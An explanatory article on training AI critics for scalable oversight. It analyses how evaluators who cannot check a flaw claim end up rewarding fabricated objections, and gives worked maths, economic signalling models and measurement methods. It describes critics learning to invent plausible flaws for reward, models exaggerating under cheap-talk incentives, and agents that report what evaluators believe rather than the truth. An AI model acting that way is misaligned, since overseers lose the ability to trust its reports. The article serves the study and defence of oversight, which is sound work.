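# When evaluators cannot tell a real flaw from an invented one: effects on training AI critics and the models they criticise

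## How AI critics help people evaluate AI work

An AI critic is a model that reads another AI system's work and states what is wrong with it. Developers train critics because AI systems now produce programs, research reports and mathematical proofs that few people can check unaided. Supervising work that is hard for the supervisor to judge is called scalable oversight, and criticism is one of the main methods proposed for it, because a person who would never have found an error alone may still recognise it when a critic points it out. The method can fail when the person cannot check the error even with the critic's help, because a plausible invented flaw can look just like a real one.

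The policy is the model whose answers developers want to evaluate and train. The critic claims that those answers contain particular flaws, and each claim is called a flaw claim, or objection. An evaluator (many papers say "judge"), who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides whether the objection holds. Training uses that verdict as the reward.

### One step of training

Using AI critics to help evaluators builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback. A model produces outputs, people rate or compare them, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that highly rated outputs become more likely. Since people cannot rate millions of outputs, developers usually train a second model, the reward model, on a sample of human ratings and use it to score the rest. The model therefore learns to produce what raters approve of, which matches good work only to the extent that raters can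 recognise it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) warn in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that when evaluators do not check carefully, a model may learn to give answers that look good to them but contain flaws they systematically miss.

A critic adds a stage between the answer and the rating. The policy answers a question, the critic reads both and writes an objection, and the evaluator reads all three and upholds or rejects the objection. In the simplest scheme, which Saunders and colleagues call two-step debate, the answer counts as good if and only if the objection fails. If the evaluator upholds the objection, the critic might receive a reward of 1 and the policy 0; if the evaluator rejects it, the rewards swap. The algorithm then shifts each model towards whatever earned it reward, so the truth of an objection can affect training only through the evaluator's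 verdict. Other schemes use the critic to assist an evaluator who still rates the whole answer, or reward the critic differently.

### Why checking should be easier than finding

All of this assumes that confirming a flaw someone has pointed out is easier than finding it. Software bugs are the standard example. Finding one in a large program can take days, while confirming it may only require reading one line and running a test.

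Saunders and colleagues also give the assumption a formal analogue from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much computation they require. They compare the evaluator to a computer with a modest time limit and the models to computers with no limit. A model that imitates the evaluator's own solutions can handle only problems that the evaluator could solve, the class P. A model that learns from the evaluator's verdicts on answers can reach problems whose solutions the evaluator can check, the class NP. Adding a critic extends this one level higher, to questions of the form "is there an answer to which no valid objection exists?" The critic searches for an objection, and the evaluator only has to recognise whether it is valid. The analogy assumes that the evaluator always does this correctly, because the time-limited computer makes no errors when it checks.

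Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) give a more recent version of this idea in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*. They argue that confirming a 50-page proof is valid throughout may be infeasible, but that checking whether one particular step follows from the previous one is often feasible once someone alleges that it does not. They call the evidence for such an allegation a witness. A witness can be a counterexample to a lemma, a failing test case or an algebra mistake, provided that a local excerpt of the answer is enough to verify it. Their verifier has a fixed budget and marks each witness as upheld, rejected or unresolved.

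Marro and colleagues also require the verifier to be sound, meaning that it never upholds an invalid witness. Much depends on this requirement, and whether a particular person or model meets it is an empirical question. They add that some domains, such as subjective evaluation, offer no such witnesses. Saunders and colleagues concede a similar limit, using climate policy as an example. Judging a policy proposal may raise hard economic questions, and judging the answers to those questions may require predictions about the climate.

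### The summarisation experiment of 2022

This line of work began with an experiment that Saunders and colleagues ran at OpenAI. The policy's task was to summarise one aspect of a short story or article, such as its setting. Paid evaluators supplied more than 6,000 questions with summaries, along with many thousands of critiques and judgements of critiques. The team trained a single model to imitate these examples on several tasks at once. In the critique task, the model received a question and an answer and wrote a critique. In the "helpfulness" task, it received a question, an answer and a critique, and predicted whether a person would mark the critique as valid and helpful. Because the same model also wrote summaries, the critic and the policy were equally capable.

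The team then asked evaluators to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight objections from the model, sorted by predicted helpfulness, and could adopt any of them with a click. Evaluators with this help found about 50% more flaws. For model-written summaries, the share in which evaluators listed at least one flaw rose from 54% to 78%, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 on a seven-point scale.

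More objections do not necessarily mean better evaluation, because a person shown eight suggestions may accept some bad ones. Saunders and colleagues raised this worry and tested it by asking some writers to produce summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and to record the flaw. Evaluators who had the critic's help found the recorded flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those who did not, with a standard error of about five points on each figure. The writers also judged the evaluators' other objections to their summaries, and considered 71% valid when evaluators had the critic's help and 73% when they did not.

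Those last two figures are reassuring about the share of objections that were bad, but less so about the number, because valid and invalid objections both increased by somewhat more than half when evaluators had assistance. By the paper's averages, valid objections rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39.

During training, the prompt contained a question about whether the answer had any flaws and a request for one of them if so, and the critique task always began after a "yes". The critic therefore could not abstain, and wrote an objection even to a perfect answer. Filtering relied on two scores. The first estimated whether the answer contained any flaw, before the critic wrote its objection. The second estimated afterwards whether the objection was helpful, and was the model's probability of "yes" on the helpfulness question divided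 by its combined probability of "yes" and "no".

One published sample shows how the filter works. A summary used the word "principals" where it needed "principles". Three objections proposed the right correction and scored between 0.58 and 0.73. Two others proposed adding an "l" or an "a" and scored 0.13 and 0.15. The human labels agreed with the scores in all five cases, though in another sample an objection that a person had accepted scored only 0.16. Anyone who can spell can label these spelling objections reliably. But the helpfulness score is trained to predict human labels, so where people cannot tell a true objection from a false one, it is trained on unreliable labels.

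Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that misleading critiques of good outputs "may be indistinguishable" from good critiques of poor ones. They also tested two-step debate on pairs of summaries, one honest and one deliberately misleading, with discouraging results. The model identified the honest summary less accurately when it relied on the helpfulness of its best objection to each summary than when it directly estimated whether each had flaws. This held however many objections it could choose from. They suspect that the helpfulness score favoured nit-picking over pointing out serious flaws, and they did not draw conclusions from this result about debate with larger models.

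The experiment was an easy test of the method. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), says that a person needs only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary, and every evaluator could reread the passage. The critic also learned only by imitation, so it was unlikely to write objections that no human would have written. Reinforcement learning, which OpenAI later used to train a code critic called CriticGPT, makes such objections more likely.

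### Claims beyond verification

A flaw claim is beyond verification for an evaluator who cannot determine whether it is true with the time, tools and expertise available. A specialist may settle in an hour an objection that a good mathematician from another field could not, but may fail if given five minutes. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents attempts at ten research-level problems, notes that correctness "is hard to establish without expert review", though the right expert can be well able to check the same proofs. Marro and colleagues can return "unresolved" when the budget runs out and drop the case. A training loop that needs a number for every objection has to assign a reward to "unresolved" or discard the example.

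Objections can also be genuine, knowingly invented or sincerely mistaken. A genuine objection is true of the answer. The other two kinds are false, but a critic that knowingly invents an objection has information that it is false, while a sincerely mistaken critic is giving its best estimate. People often make sincere mistakes about proofs. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI had been confident in one First Proof attempt that turned out to be incorrect after expert feedback.

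A fabricated claim here means any plausible but false claim of a flaw, whether the critic invented it knowingly or training merely favoured producing it. One term is useful for both cases because the reward depends on the text of the objection and the evaluator's verdict, so an evaluator who cannot check a false claim will reward it equally in either case. The difference matters more for remedies, since a method that gets a critic to report its own best estimate could expose a knowing invention but would not correct a sincere mistake.

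A critic can also make false claims about answers that really are bad. Saunders and colleagues found that their model was better at recognising poor summaries than at explaining what was wrong with them, and that larger models did not close this gap. A critic that must always name a flaw may therefore correctly suspect that an answer is bad but invent the reason.

### Two objections to one proof

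The following example is made up. A policy returns a 60-page proof that a certain equation always has a solution. The evaluator is a competent mathematician from another field who has one afternoon and cannot follow the central argument. The critic could raise either of two objections:

- Lemma 7 treats the constant in its estimate as fixed, but the constant grows with n. The step on page 41, which lets n go to infinity, therefore fails.
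- Lemma 19 uses a theorem that requires a closed set, but the set constructed in section 4 leaves out part of its boundary. The sequence on page 52 may therefore converge to a point outside the set.

The Lemma 7 objection is true, but the Lemma 19 objection is invented, since the set does contain its whole boundary. Both are equally fluent, and each names a lemma, gives a reason and traces the damage to a page. They look like the witnesses that Marro and colleagues describe, but an evaluator can't settle either one by reading a single passage. Checking the constant in the first objection would mean reconstructing twenty pages of estimates, and checking the boundary in the second would mean understanding a set that section 4 defines only indirectly. Specific detail is a poor substitute for this checking. *Tampered ML* (2026) found that AI models judging research proposals reward specific detail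 and conventional practice even when the flaw lies in those details or practices. An evaluator who upholds the Lemma 7 objection because it is precise has the same reason to uphold the Lemma 19 objection.

Proofs that readers struggle to check are now common enough to be a practical problem. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, which an unreleased model had largely written. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Human readers had to check the rest. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*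 attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones.

A sign error fits the assumption about checking fairly well, because a reader in the field can often confirm it once someone points to the line. Other objections are much harder to confirm. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that when its writer asked GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, about the release, the model called at least one high-profile result "a serious hallucination". The same article describes a senior mathematician who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. A reader in his position could get an objection to the AI-generated proof from another AI system, but would find neither the proof nor the objection easy to check.

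## What an evaluator can infer from a claim that cannot be checked

The mathematician with one afternoon must still judge both the Lemma 7 objection and the Lemma 19 objection. What she can conclude about each depends on how often she would see an objection like it if it were true, and how often if it were false. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief given new evidence, uses those two frequencies to update her belief that the objection is true.

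### When true and false claims look the same

Let x stand for everything the evaluator sees: the policy's answer, the text of the objection, and the results of any checks she had time to run. In terms of odds, Bayes' theorem is:

odds that the claim is genuine after seeing x = odds before seeing x × P(x | genuine) / P(x | fabricated)

Here P(x | genuine) is the probability of seeing exactly x when the claim is genuine, and the fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. If x turns up three times as often with genuine claims as with fabricated ones, the odds that the claim is genuine triple. If it turns up equally often with both, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. In that case, an evaluator who thought that half of such objections were true before reading this one should still think so afterwards, however carefully she read it. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) calls a signal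 neutral if it leaves every prior belief unchanged, which happens only if the signal is equally probable in every state of the world.

Let r(x) be the reward given when the evaluator sees x. The expected reward is the sum of r(x) × P(x | genuine) over all possible x for a genuine claim, and the sum of r(x) × P(x | fabricated) for a fabricated one. If the two probabilities are equal for every x, the expected rewards are equal whatever function r is. Using a longer rubric, or averaging the verdicts of ten judges who read the same text and can check no more of it than the evaluator can, doesn't change this, because the reward is still a function of x.

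*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives an example without probabilities, in which a judge reads only the final answer of a worked solution. Sorting the solutions by final answer gives ten groups, each with one valid and one flawed solution. No rubric based only on the final answer can separate the two, however long it is. An observer who reads only the reasoning can tell them apart, so adding that observer helps, while thinking more about the final answer does not.

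More data of the same kind does not help either. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic checker supplies the reward. The proof compares a world where every response the checker accepts is correct with one where some accepted responses are hacks, which pass the check without being correct. The checker returns the same rewards in both worlds, so the whole training record has the same distribution. A monitor who sees only that record will therefore raise the alarm equally often in either world, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. The monitor may still happen to be right in one of them. The proof assumes that nothing observed during training distinguishes the two worlds.

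### When they differ a little

An exact ratio of 1 for every x is a strong condition, and most evaluators can check something. Suppose a quick look at the passage an objection cites has three possible results, with these (made-up) frequencies:

| Result of a quick look | Genuine claims | Fabricated claims |
|---|---|---|
| The passage supports the objection | 30% | 10% |
| Unclear | 70% | 70% |
| The passage contradicts the objection | 0% | 20% |

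The total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each possible x. Here that gives ½ × (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

For any reward between 0 and 1, the expected reward for genuine claims exceeds the expected reward for fabricated ones by at most the total variation distance between their distributions. The difference between the two expectations is the sum over x of r(x) × [P(x | genuine) − P(x | fabricated)]. It is largest when r is 1 wherever the bracket is positive and 0 wherever it is negative, which leaves the sum of the positive brackets. Because each distribution adds up to 1, the positive and negative brackets have totals of equal size, so the positive ones add up to half the sum of the absolute differences,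 which is the total variation distance. A reward that runs from 0 to 10 multiplies the bound by ten, but it also multiplies the expected reward for fabricated claims by ten.

A verdict is a reward of this kind, with 1 for "upheld" and 0 for "rejected". Separation is the rate at which an evaluator accepts genuine claims minus the rate at which it accepts fabricated ones, so it can never exceed the total variation distance. In the table, an evaluator that upholds only supported claims accepts 30% of genuine claims and 10% of fabricated ones, for a separation of 0.2. A lenient evaluator that rejects only contradicted claims accepts 100% and 80%, which is also 0.2. Both reach the maximum because they differ only on unclear cases, which make up 70% of genuine claims and 70% of fabricated ones. If genuine and fabricated claims were equally common, no rule could classify more than 60% of them correctly.

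Separation can fall short of the bound. An evaluator who skips the quick look and judges by fluency may have a separation of zero even though the passages contain some information. Separation can be negative if the evaluator favours specific detail and the invented claims have more of it. Separation depends on how a particular evaluator uses the information that the distance describes, and developers can only measure separation by giving that evaluator claims whose truth they already know.

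### The same sentence from two critics

The fact that a critic objected may be informative even when the wording of the objection doesn't help the evaluator tell whether the flaw is real. Suppose that 20% of a policy's answers contain a deep flaw that the evaluator cannot check, and that a critic correctly names the flaw in 80% of these answers but invents one in 5% of the sound answers. Out of 1,000 answers, 200 are flawed and 800 are sound, so the critic makes 160 genuine claims and 40 fabricated ones. The probability that an answer is flawed rises from 0.2 to 160/200, or 0.8, when the critic objects, and falls to 40/800, or 0.05, when it does not.

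A second critic objects to every answer, naming the real flaw if there is one and inventing one otherwise. Its objection leaves the probability of a flaw at 0.2. Both critics could raise the Lemma 7 objection in the same words, but an evaluator would have good reason to believe it only from the first.

An evaluator can hold a belief of 0.8 and still have zero separation. If she knows the selective critic's track record, she does well to uphold all 200 of its objections, and she will be right 160 times. But she then accepts 100% of both the genuine and the fabricated claims. If the critic receives a reward of 1 for each upheld objection, it gets as much for each of the 40 false alarms as for a real discovery.

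Because the evaluator trusts its objections, the critic can also earn more reward by objecting more often. If silence earns nothing, training will tend to push the selective critic towards objecting to the 800 answers on which it stayed silent. Suppose the evaluator keeps upholding objections as long as at least half are genuine. The critic can then raise its false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% of sound answers, which gives 160 genuine claims and 160 fabricated ones. Its reward rises from 200 to 320, although it finds no more real flaws.

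An evaluator who knows the base rate could notice this from the number of objections alone, because if only 200 answers are flawed, at least 120 of the 320 objections must be false. But the count is a weak safeguard. A critic that objects to 200 answers at random makes as many objections as the selective critic, even though on average only 40 of those answers are flawed.

### Cheap talk

Economists have studied a very similar problem since the early 1980s, using models in which an informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then acts. They call the message cheap talk if it affects the players only through the receiver's response. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender whose private information is a single number. Both players want a higher action when the number is higher, but the sender always wants a somewhat higher action than the receiver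 does. In equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, the sender reveals only which of several intervals the number lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem stands.

For example, suppose the number is the severity of a flaw, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The evaluator wants to give the flaw its true score, the critic wants a score 0.1 higher, and each one's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the score given and the score it wants. The most informative equilibrium has only two messages. "Minor" covers severities below 0.3 and "serious" covers the rest, and the evaluator responds with the average of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. A critic with a flaw of exactly 0.3 is indifferent between the messages because it wants a score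 of 0.4, which is equally far from both averages. With more than two categories, critics would exaggerate into the next one up, so the evaluator could not rely on the messages. If the critic wants a score at least 0.25 too high, even two categories are unreliable and the evaluator learns nothing.

That critic's incentives at least depend on severity. A critic rewarded whenever the evaluator upholds its objection has the same incentive to win whether the objection is true or false. *Signaling Games* (2007), a survey of the field, explains why communication then fails. If every type of sender prefers the same action, the receiver can take only one action in equilibrium. If some wording were more likely to win, critics with fabricated claims would use it too, and it would stop being evidence. The survey also notes that an equilibrium with no communication, which economists call babbling, always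 exists, even when sender and receiver want exactly the same thing. The critic gains nothing by making its objections informative if the evaluator ignores them all, and the evaluator is right to ignore them if they are uninformative.

These results assume a receiver who understands the sender's incentives and responds correctly. Real evaluators can keep trusting a critic after its objections have stopped being informative. *Verification Required* (2026) ran tournaments between language-model agents that exchanged information of mixed credibility, where verification could require resources or be incomplete. The agents took some account of credibility but fell well short of the best achievable play, and better senders tended to be worse receivers. A model that argues well may therefore be a poor judge of other models' arguments.

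### Evidence that the receiver can check

Other economic models reach the opposite conclusion, but they depend on the assumption that claims can be checked. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered a seller who may stay silent or be vague but cannot lie, because buyers can verify any statement afterwards at no cost. His example is a box that might hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. If the seller writes "at least six" on the label, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, they should conclude that a box with no label is empty. Knowing this, the seller does best to disclose the exact number.

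Milgrom's paper proves a similar result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product, who may hide any of them but cannot misreport them. If buyers respond sensibly to every report, including reports they did not expect, the salesman discloses everything that matters to them. Milgrom acknowledges that this requires a strong assumption, that buyers can verify even the salesman's statement that he has reported everything he knows. In another version, the buyer can take in only some of the data. In equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the weakest one reported. An evaluator with one afternoon is in much the same position as this buyer. Even if she could check every objection she read, the critic would have selected them, so she should discount them accordingly.

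Full disclosure depends on good sellers being able to make statements that bad sellers cannot, so it fails when buyers have no way to check. If anyone can print "at least 100 apples" on an empty box, buyers cannot use the label to tell a full box from an empty one. Grossman treats a claim that the seller will not guarantee as equivalent to saying nothing. His example is a doctor who says he is the best ulcer doctor in the world. The claim may be true and valuable, but proving it could mean giving the patient four years of medical training, so the patient cannot distinguish him from a worse doctor who says the same thing. An evaluator reading the Lemma 7 objection is in the same position as the patient.

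The evaluator could copy Grossman's buyers and treat any objection without checkable evidence as no objection. Critics would then have a strong reason to supply a counterexample or a failing test whenever one existed. But she would also dismiss every genuine claim for which no evidence is practical to produce and check, including claims about deep flaws that are among those she most needs help with.

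### Claims with some checkable consequences

Many claims that an evaluator cannot verify directly still imply something she can check. Grossman's solution for uncheckable quality relies on this. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car was built but can see whether it breaks down, so the seller can offer a warranty against breakdown. In his model, a full warranty leaves the buyer equally well off whether or not the car breaks down, so the buyer no longer needs to know its quality. A lawyer who charges $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss makes a similar offer to a client who cannot assess legal skill.

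A flaw claim can also have consequences that an evaluator can test. If a bug is real, the program should fail on some input, and if a lemma is false, a computer may find a small counterexample. Suppose such a test exposes 30% of fabricated claims and never rejects a genuine one. An evaluator who upholds every claim that passes will uphold all the genuine claims and 70% of the fabricated ones, so her separation rises from zero to 0.3. Because so many fabricated claims pass, her belief that a passing claim is genuine rises only from 0.5 to about 0.59. The difference in reward is still useful for training, and penalising claims that fail the test would widen it.

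However, the 30% is an average over the fabrications this critic currently produces. If the critic learns to invent flaws only where the test does not reach, the figure falls to zero and the earlier result holds again.

AI debate is meant to produce checkable consequences systematically. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) explains that powerful agents break a hard question down, step by step, into disagreements that a judge with limited resources can resolve. In the Lemma 19 dispute, the policy and the critic might narrow their disagreement to whether one particular point belongs to the set. This helps only if the judge can check the final disagreement. The paper adds that a judge may verify the right proposition and still accept an interpretation of the evidence that a debater chose strategically. For example, a judge could correctly confirm that a constant grows with n and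 then take the critic's word for how much this damages the proof.

### When inventing costs more than finding

Cheap talk models assume that lying is in itself no worse for the sender than telling the truth. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, drops this assumption and gives the sender a loss that grows with the size of the misstatement, multiplied by a number k. At k = 0 the model is ordinary cheap talk, and as k becomes very large the sender comes close to telling the truth. In between, senders almost always exaggerate. The receiver expects this and discounts what she hears, so she is not systematically deceived, but she can never tell all the highest types of sender apart, because different types send the same strongest messages. Kartik lists several sources of this loss, including penalties after random audits, the effort of falsifying evidence, and people's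 dislike of lying.

If inventing a convincing flaw takes more effort than finding a real one, a critic will be honest only when the answer has a real flaw to find. Suppose the evaluator upholds every objection, the critic receives a reward of 1 for each, and the effort involved subtracts 0.1 for finding a real flaw and 0.3 for inventing one. On a flawed answer, the critic ends up with 0.9 if it reports a real flaw and 0.7 if it invents one, so it reports the real one. On a sound answer, it can invent a flaw for 0.7 or stay silent for 0, so it invents one. The critic therefore objects to every answer, and an objection leaves the probability of a flaw at 0.2, even though the critic prefers genuine claims whenever they are available. It would stay silent on sound answers only if the effort of inventing a flaw outweighed the reward.

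For deep flaws, it is also doubtful that finding a real one is easier than inventing a false one. Finding the Lemma 7 problem requires tracking a constant through twenty pages, while inventing the Lemma 19 problem takes some knowledge of what such problems usually look like. Ordinary training also doesn't penalise effort unless the developer adds a penalty, so difficulty matters mainly because the critic is more likely to produce the easier behaviour first and have it reinforced.

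### When the evaluator knows the critic's record

In practice, the selective critic's 0.8 would come from a record of past objections whose truth eventually became known, perhaps because specialists checked a sample. A good record can justify believing a claim that the evaluator cannot check at all, just as a patient can reasonably believe a doctor whose diagnoses have usually been right.

The record supports the next claim only if the past claims resemble it and the critic's habits haven't changed since. If the developer stops training the critic, its habits stay fixed and the 0.8 may last, at least for similar answers. If the evaluator's verdicts continue to train the critic, each update can make the record less relevant, and extra false alarms earn the critic more reward because the record has led the evaluator to trust it. The record also raises the evaluator's belief in every objection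 equally, so it doesn't help the evaluator tell the 40 false ones from the 160 true ones.

The claims in a critic's record may not resemble one that cannot be checked, because the record contains only claims that somebody managed to check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an agent that predicts whether code is correct and an evaluator who gives feedback based on their own best guess. The agent may become an "evaluation simulator", which reports what the evaluator believes instead of what is true. The paper proves that every robustly capable agent becomes one if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern that the agent can learn. The risk remains even with perfect feedback during training if the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training. A critic that reports real flaws and one that predicts the evaluator's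 opinion would have equally good records on every claim the evaluator judged correctly, and would differ only on claims the evaluator gets wrong.

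## Testing whether an evaluator can separate true objections from false ones

Before training begins, developers can measure how well an evaluator separates true objections from false ones by using objections that someone else has already determined to be true or false. They can't learn anything new about the evaluator from a critic's track record if that record consists of the evaluator's own verdicts.

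### Running the test

The test has five steps:

1. Collect answers like those the policy will produce, some flawed and some sound, and establish which are which without relying on the evaluator. The information could come from hidden software tests, a specialist with plenty of time, or a person who planted a flaw and recorded where it was.
2. Have the critic write objections to both kinds of answer, and have the outside source label each objection as true or false.
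3. Shuffle the objections, remove the labels, and show each one to the evaluator with the answer it concerns. Allow the same time and tools as in training.
4. Take the share of true objections that the evaluator upholds and subtract the share of false ones to get the separation.
5. Repeat the calculation for groups of increasing difficulty, measured for instance by how long the specialist needed to settle each objection.

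The same critic should write both the true and the false objections. If specialists wrote the true ones and a model invented the false ones, the evaluator might tell them apart by style and score higher than it would during training.

Labelling each answer as correct or flawed is not enough to test an evaluator, because a critic may name the wrong bug in a program that does have one. An evaluator who upholds that objection has accepted an invented flaw.

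### How many claims the test needs

Two acceptance rates will usually differ a little by chance. Suppose the evaluator accepts a share g of the genuine claims and a share f of the fabricated ones, and the test uses n of each. The standard error of the separation, which measures how much it would typically vary between repetitions of the test, is:

standard error = √[(g(1 − g) + f(1 − f)) / n]

When both rates are near one half, the standard error of the separation is about √(0.5/n), where n is the number of claims of each kind. With 200 of each kind, the standard error is 0.05, so a measured separation of 0.1 is two standard errors above zero, a common threshold for ruling out chance. With 50 of each kind, the standard error is 0.1, so the same result would be only one standard error above zero, which is weak evidence of any real separation.

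Even 200 claims of each kind is a fairly small sample. If the true separation is exactly 0.1, about half of all tests of this size will measure less than that and miss the threshold. Detecting a separation of 0.1 four times out of five takes about 390 claims of each kind. If a test with 200 of each measures zero separation, the true value could still be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.1. Several objections to one answer provide less information than the same number spread over different answers, because an evaluator who misreads the answer may misjudge every objection to it.

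Each level of difficulty needs its own sample. The following made-up results use 200 claims of each kind per row:

| Time a specialist needs to settle the claim | Genuine claims accepted | Fabricated claims accepted | Separation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 minutes | 85% | 20% | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| 10 minutes to an hour | 70% | 45% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| More than an hour | 60% | 55% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

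The separation across all 1,200 claims is respectable, at about 0.32. But the evaluator may be doing no better than guessing on the claims in the last row, where a critic's help would be most valuable.

### The Matthews correlation coefficient

Some studies report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) instead of separation. It is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, which here are whether a claim is genuine and whether the evaluator accepts it. Let TP and FN be the numbers of genuine claims that the evaluator accepts and rejects, and FP and TN the numbers of fabricated claims that it accepts and rejects. Then:

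MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and is 0 when separation is 0. If the evaluator accepts everything or rejects everything, the formula divides by zero, and researchers usually set the coefficient to 0. Otherwise, if b is the share of claims that are genuine and a is the share that the evaluator accepts, the two measures have a simple relationship:

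MCC = separation × √[b(1 − b) / (a(1 − a))]

The MCC therefore varies with the share of genuine claims in the test, even when separation stays the same. An evaluator that accepts 60% of genuine claims and 50% of fabricated ones has a separation of 0.1 whatever the mix, but its MCC is 0.10 if half the claims are genuine and 0.06 if only a tenth are.

An evaluator's leniency also affects its MCC. The strict and lenient evaluators in the earlier example of a quick look both have a separation of 0.2, so a genuine claim gives the critic the same advantage with either. But with equal numbers of genuine and fabricated claims, the strict evaluator's MCC is 0.25 and the lenient one's is 0.33. Developers therefore need a and b as well as a published MCC to work out a critic's incentives.

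### A source of errors that experts have marked

Labelled claims are expensive because specialists have to write or check them. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five collections of worked answers with expert notes on the errors. They cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, a constructed language with strict grammar.

GPT-4 drafted a flawed solution to each of 191 difficult science questions. Specialists, most with PhDs, then revised many of the drafts, with instructions to make the errors subtle enough to deceive a non-expert who had time to search the internet. The medical collection uses errors that GPT-4 made on exam questions without being asked to, and two clinicians reviewed each answer. Even experts cannot always supply the labels that a test needs. For 97 of the 319 medical questions, neither clinician chose the answer in the official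 key, so the team marked those questions as unreliable.

The programming collection comes closest to the test described above. It contains 648 programs, about half of them with a bug. GPT-4 wrote one argument that each program works and another that it doesn't, and two programmers reviewed both. In one task, an evaluator reads a program and one of the arguments, and decides whether the argument is right about the program. The published results imply these acceptance rates:

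| Evaluator | Accurate arguments accepted | Inaccurate arguments accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human programmers | 93.4% | 8.4% | 0.85 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 13.3% | 0.82 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.1% | 10.2% | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 82.0% | 34.6% | 0.47 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.8% | 8.2% | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.8% | 25.8% | 0.35 |

The last column pools arguments that a program fails with arguments that it works, so it only approximates the separation for flaw claims. The models tested are also well behind those of 2026. But the table shows how much evaluators can differ on the same material, and that an evaluator can accept few false arguments simply because it is strict. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted the fewest inaccurate arguments, but it also rejected more than half of the accurate ones.

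In a harder task, evaluators had to explain what was wrong with arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. Models did so correctly in only 7% to 24% of cases, and human programmers in 26%. Recchia and colleagues caution that the low agreement among experts may partly reflect ambiguity in the task. Still, if evaluators struggle to spot bad reasons behind a correct verdict, a critic that predicts a program is broken could often earn its reward by inventing a bug.

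Developers can use these collections to try out a test, but they would still need objections from their own critic. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that planted errors may differ from the errors made by deceptive models or models trained in debate. By early 2025, leading models matched or beat the estimated human level on most of the collections, with Lojban the clearest exception.

### Five pairs of AI models

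The evaluator's verdict on an objection affects the policy by influencing the verdict on the answer. The corresponding measure for answers is the acceptance gap, the rate at which an evaluator accepts sound answers minus the rate at which it accepts flawed ones. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated whether a critic helps a weaker AI judge tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

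In the protocol, a model called the proposer writes a solution. A critic, which is another copy of the same model, agrees or disagrees with the solution and gives reasons. After two rounds of speeches from both, a weaker model from the same family judges whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems with hidden tests and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one.

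The main score was macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for correct answers and one for incorrect answers. Each F1 score combines precision (the share of answers the judge puts in that class that belong there) with recall (the share of answers belonging to that class that the judge puts there).

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Solved alone by proposer / judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
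|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

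The critic mainly helped judges reject wrong answers. For the larger Qwen pair, the share of all answers that were wrong but accepted by the judge fell from 16.0% to 8.7%, while the share that were correct but rejected stayed at about 3.5%. Combined with the proposer's accuracy, these figures imply that the acceptance gap rose from roughly 0.34 to 0.62. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message.

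With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points, because the judge did better without a critic and about as well as before with one. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the more robust estimate. They did not rerun the puzzles with the simpler prompt, so the gains there might also shrink. For the two pairs that showed no benefit, the experiment was too small to rule out gains of up to about 3 to 5 points.

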